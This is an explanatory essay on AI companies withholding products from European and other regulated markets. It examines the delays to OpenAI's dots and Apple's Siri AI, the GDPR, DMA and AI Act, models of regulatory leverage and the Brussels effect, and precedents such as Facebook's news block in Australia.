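# Withholding AI products from regulated markets, and what it shows about regulators' leverage

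## What it means to withhold an AI product, and why access to a market gives regulators power

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) products often offer them in some countries and not in others. On 29 September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, introduced dots, which are agents that keep working on a user's tasks between conversations and can browse the web, send email and make purchases. Subscribers to the Pro plan were among the first to get them, except in the European Economic Area (the 27 EU countries plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), Switzerland and the United Kingdom, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). *ChatGPT do Evropy na moment pustilo úžasnou funkci* (Kurfürst, 2026) reports that dots appeared in the app for European subscribers one morning in November and disappeared a few hours later, apparently because of a technical error. European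 subscribers officially got access on 2 December, nine weeks after the launch. On the same day OpenAI extended dots to a cheaper plan, which it said gains in computing efficiency had made possible, according to *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026). Forlini gives no reason for the delay in Europe.

Withholding an AI product means keeping it out of one jurisdiction, for a time or for good, while offering it elsewhere. The practice is relevant to disputes over whether strict rules deprive people of useful products and whether a government can make a foreign company change what it sells. It also matters for safety, because a rule that binds only those who sell in a market may not apply to a company that stays out.

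### The forms withholding takes

Delay is the most intuitive form of withholding, and the hardest to recognise while it lasts. ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk aloud with the chatbot, reached the EU on 22 October 2024, months after the United States and the UK. Until then, nobody outside the company could tell whether it was late or would never come. Sometimes a company rules out a launch. In October 2026, AppleInsider's *Europe's clashing with Apple means no HomeView for the EU* described a whole Apple device with no EU release.

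Companies enforce a delay or refusal through geofencing, which blocks users by the location of their connection, the country of their account or their payment address. Users can get around geofences, usually with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a connection appear to start in another country. TechRadar's *Finally, Europe can use ChatGPT Advanced Voice mode without a VPN* (2024) alludes to this workaround in its headline.

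In a stripped release, the company sells the product but leaves something out. Apple sells iPhones in the EU without Siri AI, its new assistant. ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026) reports that each side holds the other responsible. Companies sometimes withhold features outside Europe too. In October 2024 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, announced facial recognition to verify users' identity and help them recover hacked accounts. Meta left the EU, the UK, Texas and Illinois out of its identity tests, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2024).

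A geofence does little to restrict a model that anyone can download and copy. A developer who publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, can instead write the exclusion into the licence. Meta did this in September 2024 with the image-reading models in its Llama 3.2 family. The licence gave no rights in those models to people domiciled in the EU or to companies with their principal place of business there, though people there could still use products that others had built on the models.

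When a company withdraws a product after an order, a regulator has already acted, usually in public, and given its reasons. In March 2023, for example, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there and restored it about four weeks later. When a company instead delays a product or releases it without some features, it usually decides before any regulator has ruled, and outsiders depend on the company's own account as evidence of why.

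Many AI products are missing from a market for reasons unrelated to regulation. The company may be short of computing power, may not yet support the local language, or may lack a local partner such as a bank or a telephone network. Checking where else a product is unavailable helps to identify the reason. In October 2026, OpenAI offered its tool for linking bank accounts to ChatGPT only in the United States, and it began a test of text messaging with dots only there. Users in Japan had to wait just as users in Germany did, so European law is a poor explanation for either limit.

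It is often unclear how much regulation explains a delay. Advertising in ChatGPT began as an American pilot in February 2026 and expanded to Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the UK, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea before it reached 31 European markets on 24 August. Digiday's *OpenAI's ads business hits Europe at the six month mark* attributes the later European launch to regulation, chiefly EU data protection law. But the UK kept a close copy of that law when it left the EU, and it got the advertisements earlier, so the wording of the law cannot fully explain the delay. Enforcement, market size or simply the order of the rollout may also have contributed.

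The reason for the regional limit on dots is also unclear. Scarce computing power would explain a small launch, but not why a Pro subscriber in Canada could have dots when one in France could not. Still, a company that must ration a product may well leave out the region where its lawyers have the most left to do. The excluded area is not firm evidence of the cause either. It matches the area covered by OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*, a separate contract for residents of the EEA, Switzerland and the UK, and only the EEA part of that area comes under EU law. OpenAI may have been following a legal boundary, or merely its own administrative one.

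### The three European laws that companies cite

When companies blame the law for a product's absence from Europe, they usually name one of three laws. Taylor Wessing's review of the 2024 cases includes an example of each: the Digital Markets Act for Apple's AI features, the AI Act for OpenAI's voice mode, and the General Data Protection Regulation for Meta's plan to train models on public posts. These laws apply to different companies, at different times, and for different reasons.

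The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, governs personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person. A company needs a legal ground for each use of this data, such as the person's consent or a "legitimate interest" of the company that the person's own interests do not outweigh. The company must also tell people what it does with their data, collect no more than it needs, and answer requests to see, correct or erase it. For an AI developer, these duties cover personal data in the posts and web pages used for training and in what users type. The GDPR binds companies established in the EU, and companies abroad that offer goods or services to people there or monitor their behaviour, regardless of the company's size or the power of its model. National authorities enforce it. They can order a company to stop processing data, as Italy's did,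 and can fine it up to €20 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is a competition law that binds only gatekeepers, a few very large platform companies that the European Commission, the EU's executive, has designated. The Commission presumes that a company qualifies if it has at least €7.5 billion in yearly EU turnover or a market value of €75 billion, and runs a service with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. Apple and Meta are both gatekeepers. Among other duties, a gatekeeper must not combine personal data from its different services without consent, and must not rank its own products above those of rivals. The most important duty for AI assistants is interoperability, which requires a gatekeeper that controls an operating system to give rivals' products access to the same device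 and system functions that its own products use. This duty can therefore apply to a new AI feature simply because the gatekeeper has built it into a phone's operating system. The maximum fine is 10 per cent of worldwide turnover, or 20 per cent for a repeated infringement. A developer that the Commission has not designated has no duties under the DMA and cannot convincingly blame it for launching an app late.

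The AI Act sorts AI systems by use and risk. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and sets requirements for risk management, data quality and human oversight in "high-risk" systems, such as those employers use in hiring. It also requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with AI or with AI-made content. Providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and which developers can build into many products, must document their models, publish a summary of the training data and respect copyright holders who opt out of text and data mining. Providers of the most capable models have further safety duties. The Act applies when a provider places a system or model on the EU market or puts a system into service there, wherever the provider has its headquarters. According to Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), it also applies to companies outside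 the EU when people use a system's output inside it. Fines run up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for the banned practices, and up to €15 million or 3 per cent for most other breaches, including those by providers of general-purpose models.

The Act's duties take effect in stages. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moved several of the dates. The timetable below includes those changes.

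| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to enforce those duties and impose fines; most transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material; marking of AI-made content by systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 |
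| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for general-purpose models already on the market before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for stand-alone systems, for example in hiring, education and policing |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, for example medical devices |

The duties on general-purpose models thus took effect a year before the power to punish breaches, and the 2026 amendments changed neither date. The amendments did postpone the high-risk rules, most of which would otherwise have applied from August 2026. In the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lawmakers explained that technical standards and national supervisory bodies were late, which had made compliance more burdensome than they had expected. The Commission had also proposed changes to the GDPR in the same package, but those were still under negotiation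 when the AI amendments took effect, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

Comparing a product's release date with the date a rule took effect is a useful check on what companies say about delays. Press reports in 2024 linked the late arrival of ChatGPT's voice mode in Europe to the AI Act's ban on systems that infer people's emotions. That ban covers only workplaces and education, as Taylor Wessing pointed out, and it did not apply until February 2025, more than three months after Europeans got the feature. A company may prepare for a rule before it applies, but a rule that is not yet in force is a weaker explanation for withholding a product than one that is.

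### How access to a market becomes leverage

The European Commission can attach conditions to selling products in Europe, though it cannot order a Californian company to design its products in a certain way for Americans. The company then has to decide whether selling in Europe is worth meeting those conditions. This is the source of regulatory leverage, a regulator's ability to make a company do what it would not otherwise have done.

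The decision comes down to a comparison. Let *V* be the profit a company expects from serving the market before it counts the cost of the rules, *C* the cost of complying (including any revenue it loses by changing the product), *F* the fine it would face if a regulator found a breach, and *p* the chance of that happening despite its efforts. On money alone, the company does better to enter when

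*V* > *C* + *pF*.

The value of the market limits a regulator's leverage. If complying with a rule costs more than *V* − *pF*, the company does better to stay out, and the regulator gets no change in the product. Doubt about what the law means raises *p*, so even a rule that is cheap to follow can keep a company out if nobody can say what counts as compliance.

All three laws calculate the largest fines from worldwide turnover, which makes *F* large compared with the market at stake. Suppose a company has annual revenue of €100 billion, €20 billion of it from the EU. Its maximum fine would be €4 billion under the GDPR, €7 billion under the AI Act and €10 billion for a first infringement of the DMA. The DMA fine would equal half a year's European revenue, or two years' if Europe brought in only €5 billion. A company already committed to Europe would find this threat hard to ignore, while one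 with few European sales and an unclear legal position has a reason to wait. Actual fines may fall far below these maximums.

A regulator's leverage also tends to grow after a company enters the market, because the company then has customers, contracts and staff to lose, and the regulator gains ways to bargain. Under the 2026 amendments, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, also supervises most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. During an investigation, the company may offer commitments, and the AI Office may make them legally binding. The office can impose daily penalties on a company that breaks them. It also has the powers of a market surveillance authority, which include restricting a system or having it withdrawn.

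### The Brussels effect and its five conditions

The EU's influence over what companies do in the rest of the world is distinct from its leverage over what they do in Europe. Anu Bradford, a legal scholar at Columbia University, named this wider influence in a 2012 article, *The Brussels Effect*, and later in a book. The term refers to the spread of EU rules beyond the EU without any treaty or threat. In *The European Union in a globalised world*, an interview about the book, Bradford (2021) distinguishes two routes. In the de facto effect, companies adjust to EU rules to sell in the EU, then follow the same rules everywhere because one standard costs less than several. In the de jure effect, other governments pass laws modelled on the EU's. They may do so because companies that already comply lobby for such laws, so that local competitors bear the same costs, or because adapting a detailed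 EU text available in many languages is easier than writing a new law.

A company that withholds a product closes off the de facto route for that product, but foreign parliaments can still copy the law. If enough of them do, the company has fewer places where it can sell the product without meeting the rule.

Bradford sets five conditions, all of which must hold. Three concern the jurisdiction. It needs a consumer market large and uniform enough that companies can hardly avoid it, the regulatory capacity (institutions with skill and authority) to turn market size into enforceable rules, and the political will to make those rules strict. Strictness matters because a company that meets the strictest standard will normally satisfy the laxer ones too. In Bradford's view, the United States has long had the market and the capacity but has mostly lacked the will.

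The remaining conditions concern what the jurisdiction regulates. The target must be inelastic, meaning that it can't move away. Capital can leave for another financial centre when rules tighten, but consumers stay where they live, and a company that wants to sell to them must accept the rules that protect them. The company's conduct must also be non-divisible, meaning that the company finds it impractical, or not worth the money, to act differently in Europe than elsewhere. Bradford gives this last condition the most weight because it explains why some companies apply EU rules worldwide while others apply them only in Europe.

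She finds that non-divisibility can be legal, as with a global merger, which companies cannot complete in one country and abandon in another. It can be technical, when engineers cannot easily separate a service by region, or economic, when separate versions would lose the savings of scale. It can also be reputational, when a company could split its standards but does not want customers elsewhere to feel less well protected than Europeans.

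Many choices about AI products look divisible by these tests. OpenAI already keeps separate terms of use for Europe. The Decoder's *ChatGPT returns to WhatsApp in Europe* (2026) reported that OpenAI brought ChatGPT back to WhatsApp in July 2026, but only in the European Economic Area, after the EU forced Meta to admit rival chatbots to the messaging app. EU regulators had leverage over Meta, but it didn't bring ChatGPT back to WhatsApp outside Europe. How a developer trains a model is probably harder to divide, because training is expensive and the same model usually serves every market.

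Withholding weakens both the conditions about targets and conduct. Consumers cannot leave Europe to escape its rules, but a company can decline to serve them, so their immobility gives regulators power only while the company wants their business. If a company can cheaply geofence a product or build a European version, it has little reason to apply the European rule elsewhere.

How often companies withhold products, and with what results, is an empirical question. A product's absence is hard to interpret without knowing its cause, which could be a legal duty, a shortage of computing power, a wish to put pressure on regulators, or some mixture of these. The effects on people who went without the product also matter, as do the sales the company gave up or the money it spent on changes. If the product did arrive, comparing it with the version sold elsewhere can show what the company changed and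 whether it made the same change in other markets. When a rule is meant to prevent harm, it also matters whether the risk remains elsewhere, because a model that a company keeps from European customers may still be in use in other countries or inside the company.

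## The view that withheld products show the rules cost too much

Critics of EU regulation often treat a product's absence from Europe as evidence against the rules. They reason that a company normally wants every customer it can get, so if it turns away some of the richest in the world, complying must cost more than those customers are worth. Markeviciute (2026), a commentator on EU technology policy, observes that global technology companies increasingly cite EU regulation as the main reason they launch late in Europe or not at all.

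Apple made the case in September 2025 in *The Digital Markets Act's impacts on EU users*, which lists four features that its European customers lacked: Live Translation, which translates conversations through AirPods; iPhone Mirroring, which lets people use their phone from a Mac; and two Maps features that record the places a user visits and the routes they prefer. Apple said that the DMA made it illegal to offer these features in the EU until they also worked with other companies' products. It said that its engineers were still adapting Live Translation and had found no safe way to open up the other three, and that the Commission had rejected the changes it proposed to protect users' data. Apple concluded that a law intended to widen choice had left Europeans with "fewer choices", and objected that Samsung, the market leader for smartphones in Europe, did not have to meet the same requirement.

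Of these four features, Apple described only Live Translation as using its AI. But a day later, in its response to the Commission's review of the DMA, Apple (2025) warned that it might never be able to offer some products, especially AI products, in the EU. In June 2026 it announced that iPhones and iPads there would not get Siri AI at launch.

Within days, commentators blamed the cost of compliance. The Washington Post editorial *Why Europe won't have the new Siri* (2026) argues that companies leave a feature out in Europe when adapting it costs more than access to the European market is worth. *Apple's EU Siri AI Delay Shows DMA Reducing Competition, Auer Says* (2026), from the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), an American research centre, quotes its director of competition policy, Dirk Auer: "No company lightly withholds a flagship feature from its best-selling devices."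 Auer added that Apple would rather forgo the European market than launch on the Commission's terms.

Auer overstates what Apple gave up. Apple kept selling iPhones in Europe, and it planned to offer Siri AI there on Macs and on its Vision headset, which the DMA does not cover. It lost only the extra profit the assistant would have brought in on European phones and tablets. Suppose a company earns €10 billion a year from phones in Europe, and a new assistant would raise that by 2 per cent. The company does better to leave the assistant out if compliance costs more than €200 million a year. Withholding a whole product, and giving up all the revenue from it, is therefore stronger evidence of heavy compliance costs than leaving one feature out of a product that people will buy anyway.

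A rule can also be costly to a company without being costly overall. If Apple opens a feature to rival headphones, it loses an advantage over their makers and will count that as a cost of the rule. But the rival makers gain, and their customers may too. To show that the rules cost too much overall, critics have to count the effects on others as well as on the company.

### Who else loses

Critics are as concerned about the people who would have built something with a withheld product as about those who would have used it. When Apple withheld Siri AI from the EU, it also barred developers located there from testing or using the new features in their iPhone apps, according to its *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026). This put a developer in Berlin at a disadvantage even when selling to Americans.

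Meta and its allies had made a similar argument about AI models two years earlier. On 19 September 2024 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, signed an open letter with the heads of Spotify, Ericsson and other companies. According to Ericsson's *Open letter* (2024), without more consistent regulation Europe would miss out on "open" models, which organisations can download and adapt without sending their data elsewhere, and on multimodal models, which handle images and speech as well as text. The signatories said that public institutions and researchers were already using such models to speed up medical research, and that start-ups were getting tools they could never afford to build. Meta coordinated the letter but also caused part of the loss it predicted, because in the same month it released the Llama 3.2 image-reading models under the licence that excluded Europeans.

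Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, extended the argument to the whole economy in *The future of European competitiveness*, a report for the European Commission that same September. Draghi (2024) counted around 100 EU laws aimed at technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks. He argued that only larger companies, often from outside the EU, can afford to comply, and that young companies may choose not to operate in the EU at all. In the chapter on AI, he warned that uncertainty about the GDPR and its overlaps with the AI Act could exclude European companies from early AI innovations. ANSA (2024), the Italian news agency, reported that he said of this legislation, "We are killing our companies."

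The number of regulators is less striking than it looks, because it is a total for all member states and averages about ten per country. The research firm Cullen International (2024) counted the agencies that oversee digital networks, not the authorities that an AI developer must satisfy.

Draghi's point about company size seems at odds with the best-known cases of withholding, which involve Apple, Meta and OpenAI, companies that can all afford lawyers and engineers. The two are compatible, because a rich company may still decide that a particular launch is not worth the expense, and a small company that never enters Europe has no reason to announce it. The announced cases could therefore understate how much Europe goes without, though nobody can tell from those cases by what amount.

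Critics also argue that delay does more harm in AI than in slower industries, because developers replace their models every few months. Meta's AI assistant reached the United States in September 2023, India in June 2024 and the UK in October 2024, but the EU only in spring 2025, according to Euronews (2025). In *Nineteen thoughts on AI and Europe*, Garicano and Grimm (2026) were writing about Europe's dependence on American AI, not EU rules, but one of their points supports the critics. They argue that in competitive work such as trading or litigation, a slightly better model can bring a far larger payoff. A law firm using an older model might lose the case as a result.

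It is less clear that these losses compound. Suppose the best model becomes twice as useful every year and each new one reaches Europe three months late. Europeans would then have models about 84 per cent as useful as the best (2^(−0.25) ≈ 0.84), or 71 per cent with a six-month delay. Faster progress would widen this relative gap, but at a steady rate of progress and with a constant delay, it stays the same from year to year. A late launch also usually brings the current version of a product rather than the one people missed. Losses compound only if companies with earlier access turn their head start into something lasting, such as customers or money to invest. An article in Fortune (2025) predicted this, warning that European companies would fall behind American and Asian competitors and that talented people would leave.

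Even if that is right, regulation only partly explains Europe's position. Draghi himself pointed out that venture capitalists invested about $8 billion in AI in the EU in 2023, compared with $68 billion in the United States, and that Europe has fewer data scientists. Launching ChatGPT features everywhere on the same day would not change either of these.

### Strict rules, unclear rules and slow answers

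Companies that say regulation kept a product out of Europe may be complaining that the rules are strict, that the rules are unclear, or that regulators take too long to respond. They often make more than one of these complaints. In its response to the DMA review, Apple objected both to what the law requires and to "constantly moving goalposts" in how the Commission interprets it. Governments need to separate these complaints because if they fix the wrong problem, they may give up some protection and still not get the product.

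Stricter rules cost more to comply with, even when everyone agrees on what they mean. Making Live Translation work with other companies' headphones takes engineering, however clear the Commission's guidance is. The way to lower that cost is to require less. Apple asked the EU to repeal the DMA or, failing that, to repeal or overhaul four of its obligations, including interoperability. This would cut Apple's costs, but the companies and customers who benefit from the obligations would be worse off.

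Unclear rules pose a different problem, because a company may work hard to comply and still break the law by accident. This was the main complaint in the 2024 open letter, whose signatories asked for "harmonised, consistent, quick and clear decisions" on the use of European data to train AI, but not for the GDPR's repeal. Nils Rauer, a lawyer quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, stressed that the letter was about data and was not a challenge to the AI Act. Meta cited legal uncertainty again in July 2025, when it refused to sign the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models.

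Complaints filed by Max Schrems's organisation, noyb, led Meta to pause training on Europeans' public posts in June 2024. Yet Schrems, an Austrian lawyer and privacy campaigner, agreed with Meta that data protection authorities held conflicting views, and said that some of their guidelines showed a poor understanding of how language models work, according to Meyer (2024), in *Mark Zuckerberg says Europe needs more consistent AI regulation*.

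The remedy for conflicting views is a single binding interpretation, or fewer authorities with a say. The European Parliament's Members' Research Service (2025) describes how one company may have to comply with the GDPR, the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, each with its own deadlines, reporting procedures and enforcers. Merging some of these procedures would save work without weakening any protection. But a clear interpretation does not guarantee that a product will launch. Schrems and Meta could agree that the authorities contradicted one another and still want opposite rulings, and the authorities might have ruled clearly that Meta had no legal basis for the training. The letter's signatories also wanted more than clear decisions. They wanted decisions that would *enable* the use of European data.

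Other companies launched in Europe despite the same uncertainty. Meyer reported that X stopped training its models on Europeans' personal data and LinkedIn did not attempt to, but both kept offering their AI products there. Meta held that launching was not worthwhile if its models could not learn European idioms and culture. All three companies faced the same unclear law, so Meta's absence must be partly due to how much it valued the data.

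None of the three laws generally requires a company to get approval before it launches a chatbot, though complaints about slowness are often about slow approval. Companies are usually waiting for an answer that makes them confident enough to go ahead. Meta said its assistant "took longer than expected" to reach the EU because the Irish regulator had questions about its use of personal data for training. Apple counted more than 200 meetings with the Commission about the DMA. It would help to give regulators deadlines and more staff, and to use "sandboxes", in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision. These changes don't require weaker rules, though a regulator that must decide quickly may find it safest to refuse.

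The EU's recent changes to the AI Act show that lawmakers can relax rules without addressing the ones that delay products. In September 2025 Draghi called for a pause in the Act's rules for high-risk systems (Euronews, 2025), and in 2026 lawmakers postponed them. But these rules had not yet taken effect, and companies were mostly withholding general assistants and models. The postponement did not change the GDPR, which accounted for most regulatory delays to large language models in Europe, according to researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI cited in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026).

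The postponement had drawbacks too. BEUC, which represents consumer organisations across Europe, had argued in *Upholding consumer protections in the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) that reopening the Act would create more legal uncertainty and undermine the work of businesses that had already prepared. After the Omnibus passed, BEUC pointed out in *EU adopts the AI Omnibus* that companies using AI in hiring, credit scoring or insurance would have longer before they had to prove their systems safe.

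### The harm that the rules prevent

BEUC's main objection is that the critics count what users lose when a product is withheld but ignore what the rule protects those users from. TechRepublic quoted Sébastien Pant, BEUC's deputy head of communications, as saying that "consumers are not missing out" if a company can't guarantee that its AI products respect the law. He said such products are not yet safe to release in the EU, and that companies should adapt to existing laws, not the other way round.

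Pant's answer works better for some laws than for others, because a product can break the DMA without endangering its user. iPhone Mirroring was already available to Apple's customers elsewhere, and the Commission was concerned that rivals could not offer the same thing. Europeans who wanted the feature missed out on it in return for competition that may benefit them later. BEUC's *The Digital Markets Act is good for European consumers* (2025), a reply to Apple, makes this argument, which suits the DMA better than Pant's. It credits the DMA with giving people more choice of default browser, letting them use a Google account without Gmail, and freeing them from having to pay with Apple Pay. Agustín Reyna, BEUC's director general, added that consumers would see the benefits much faster if gatekeepers complied properly, which puts the blame for the delay back on Apple.

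Kleanthi Sardeli, a lawyer who works with noyb, said that people do not generally expect companies to train AI on their public posts, and called data protection "a fundamental human right". On this view, a good or popular assistant does not make up for a breach. Many people whose posts were used to train it may never use it, so the people who gain from the launch are not the same as those who bear the harm. Protecting privacy also does not always mean giving up the product. After the Irish regulator took X to court, the company agreed to permanently stop using Europeans' public posts to train its Grok model.

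Draghi accepts part of this objection. He wrote of "an unavoidable trade-off" between stronger safeguards set in advance and lighter rules that encourage investment, and he wanted the lighter rules without lower consumer standards. Other critics reply that the EU has never shown that stronger safeguards are worth the trade-off. The Commission's 2026 review of the DMA judged the law fit for purpose, but Markeviciute (2026), in *The EU's Digital Markets Act*, found no quantified comparison of costs and benefits in the 83-page document behind the review. The only clear economic gain she could find for smaller companies was among browsers. Aloha, a small browser, reported a 250 per cent surge in new users, and Firefox's daily users on iPhones doubled in Germany and France. The Commission attributed these gains to Article 6(3), which imposes one of the four duties that Apple wants the EU to repeal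 or overhaul.

The critics are right that this is thin evidence for a law that governs some of the world's largest companies, but it doesn't show that the benefits are small. The Brussels think tank Bruegel explains that EU digital laws take a precautionary approach, restricting companies in advance to prevent harm that might be irreversible. Harm that never happens leaves little to measure. The critics' evidence also has gaps. Apple didn't estimate how many Europeans would have used the features it held back, or how much they lost by going without them. Draghi said in his 2025 speech that the GDPR had raised the cost of data by about 20 per cent for EU companies compared with American ones, but that figure measures what companies pay and leaves out the value of the privacy that people got in return.

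## The view that withholding is a way to put pressure on regulators

Some observers think a company that withholds a product could afford to comply, but holds it back because its absence may persuade officials to soften the rule. If they are right, the company's statements about the cost of compliance are part of its bargaining position and a poor guide to the real cost.

### Exit, voice and loyal users

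The economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two ways of reacting to a disappointing organisation. People can leave (exit), or stay and complain in the hope of improving it (voice). *Exit, Voice, and the State* (Hirschman, 1978) applies this distinction to governments. When a country plans to tax its rich more heavily, the owners of capital may move their money abroad, and the threat of this can make the reform costlier or stop it. Hirschman thought this threat was much weaker against the largest and most powerful countries, because owners of capital there feel that they have nowhere else to go. They turn to voice instead, and try to influence public opinion and policy.

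A company that withholds one product combines what Hirschman called exit and voice. It keeps that product out of the market, continues to offer all its others there, and can point to the missing product when it complains. Because the EU is a very large market, Hirschman's reasoning predicts few complete departures and a lot of argument. The best-known cases fit this prediction. Apple, Meta and OpenAI have all withheld products from Europeans while continuing to do business there.

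The possibility that companies will leave can influence a government even if none of them threatens to. In 1977 the political scientist Charles Lindblom described the "privileged position of business". Governments need companies to invest and employ people, so politicians avoid policies that might drive investment away, often before any company has complained. Blokland's *Politics is no Match for Business* applies this idea to the relationship between Tesla's owner, Elon Musk, and the German state of Brandenburg, where Tesla built a factory. By the same logic, delaying an AI product in Europe could make officials there more cautious about regulating, even if the company did not intend this.

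But few people lose their jobs when a chatbot feature arrives late. In *Are We All Amazon Primed?*, Culpepper and Thelen (2020) offer an explanation that suits technology companies better, which they call "platform power". They argue that politicians hesitate to regulate the largest platforms because voters rely on them every day and would resent losing them. Some companies deliberately mobilise their users. When American cities considered unwelcome rules, Uber often added a tab to its app that let passengers complain to the city government. Good Authority, a political science site, described Google using its own services to lobby Australians against a law that would make it pay for news.

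Culpepper and Thelen expect this alliance with users to fail when an issue sets users' interests against the company's, or when people start to think as citizens and not just as consumers. After Edward Snowden revealed in 2013 that American intelligence agencies were collecting data through the big platforms, public anger helped strengthen the GDPR, then still in draft. A company that says the GDPR is holding up its product may therefore get less sympathy than one that blames the DMA, because the GDPR protects the people whose support the company wants.

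Culpepper and Thelen also expect platform power to work less well on courts and competition authorities, which do not depend on votes. In India, Facebook spent $45 million promoting Free Basics, a free but limited online service, and urged people to support it in a public consultation. The telecoms regulator objected that Facebook was turning the consultation into an "orchestrated opinion poll", and ruled against the service in February 2016. The European Commission, which enforces the DMA, is similarly insulated from voters. Airbnb still won favourable rulings from it after lobbying in which officials often saw the company as speaking for consumers.

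The theory also concerns services that people already depend on. People don't depend on an AI product they have never had, so withholding a new one probably puts less pressure on politicians than taking away a familiar service.

### How a loss on one launch can pay

A company applies this pressure by announcing that customers in one market will not get a product and naming the law responsible. Those customers see people elsewhere using it and look for someone to blame. If they blame the law, they may complain to politicians, and journalists and business groups may take up the case. Officials then have to weigh the benefits of the rule against the political damage of keeping it. If customers blame the company, the plan fails, so the company and the regulators both have a strong interest in whom the public blames.

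Withholding a product is more credible than threatening to withhold it, because the company gives up revenue. Any company can say that a rule is unbearable, but one that could comply cheaply loses a lot by staying out of the market, while one facing high compliance costs loses little. Economists call this a costly signal, meaning one that is more expensive to send when it is false.

The signal is less reliable when a company has many later products to think about. Suppose that it would earn a profit *N* by launching under the existing rule, after paying for compliance and allowing for the risk of fines. A softer rule would save it *S* in total across this product and all later ones, and withholding this one raises the chance of a softer rule by *q*. Keeping the product out for good makes financial sense when

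*qS* > *N*.

If *N* is €100 million and a softer rule would save €50 million on each of ten products, *S* is €500 million. The company gains on average if withholding raises the chance of a softer rule by more than 20 percentage points. If a delay costs €20 million, it needs to raise that chance by more than 4 points. A company with dozens of planned launches can therefore have good reason to withhold a product that would be profitable under the rule. A start-up with one product has much less to gain from bluffing, so its absence from the market is better evidence that compliance is expensive.

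Two things work against this strategy. Competitors that stay in the market can take the company's customers and will also benefit if regulators relax the rule, so each company would prefer that another withhold its product. Officials may also refuse even a sensible change, because appearing to yield would invite other companies to try the same thing.

### Three precedents

On 24 May 2023, while the EU was still drafting the AI Act, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in London that the company would try to comply but would "cease operating" in the EU if it could not. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Sam Altman Warns*, reports that his main concern was the draft's "high-risk" category, which might have covered ChatGPT. The next day Thierry Breton, the EU's industry commissioner, replied that there was "no point in attempting blackmail" (Malay Mail,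 2023). On 26 May Altman wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave (DW, *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation*, 2023).

OpenAI nevertheless got much of what it wanted, and it stayed in the EU. The version that the European Parliament approved on 14 June did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk, and gave the developers of powerful models a shorter list of duties. Altman's remark is unlikely to have caused this. Documents obtained by TIME show that OpenAI had been telling European officials since 2022, in meetings and in a seven-page paper, that general-purpose systems were not inherently high-risk. DW also noted that EU lawmakers had reached common ground on the draft earlier in May, and Altman himself said he had heard that the rules would be "pulled back". Lobbying, a form of what Hirschman called voice, probably did more for OpenAI than the talk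 of exit.

Facebook went further in Australia, announcing on 17 February 2021 that it would stop Australians from viewing or sharing news. It was responding to a bill that would have made Facebook and Google pay news publishers on terms set by third parties if the two sides could not agree, according to Axios' *Facebook to restrict users from sharing news in Australia* (2021). In the company's announcement, *Changes to Sharing and Viewing News on Facebook in Australia*, Easton (2021) said that news made up less than 4 per cent of what people saw in their feeds and that publishers gained more from Facebook than it gained from them. The block also cut off government pages and emergency services, according to Thomson Reuters.

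Six days later the government announced amendments. They are set out in Australian Treasury's *Additional amendments to News Media and Digital Platforms Mandatory Bargaining Code* (2021):

- Before applying the code to a platform, the government would have to consider the deals that the platform had already made with publishers.
- It would have to give the platform at least a month's notice.
- A platform could pay different publishers different amounts in the usual course of business without breaking the code's rule against differential treatment.
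- The two sides would have to attempt mediation before an arbitrator could choose between their final offers.

Facebook agreed to restore news and to negotiate payments in good faith. It reached an agreement with the broadcaster Seven West Media and resumed talks with another, Nine, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Facebook refriends Australia after last-minute changes to media code* (2021). Parliament passed the amended law that week.

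Both sides gained from the settlement. Facebook could avoid the code altogether by making enough deals outside it, and the government could show publishers that Facebook would pay them. The timing is good evidence that the block influenced the code's text, because the Treasurer, Josh Frydenberg, said the changes followed intensive negotiations that began after the block (Australian Treasury, *Doorstop interview, Parliament House, Canberra*, 2021). But the government's gain was temporary, as Meta said in 2024 that it would not renew Facebook's Australian deals.

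Canada passed a similar law in June 2023. Meta began blocking news on Facebook and Instagram there in August, while Google agreed in November to pay Canadian publishers C$100 million a year and kept news in its search results. Meta's block was still in place in 2026, according to The Daily Aus' *Tech giants face new News Bargaining Incentive levy*. Canadian publishers gained Google's money but lost their audience on Meta's services. The government kept its law, but Meta paid nothing under it.

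Easton had suggested a reason for the difference two years earlier, writing that Google's search engine was "inextricably intertwined with news" while Facebook could do without news. Meta's block in Canada has lasted about three years, which suggests that the company meant this. Meta may also have wanted to discourage other countries from copying the Canadian law.

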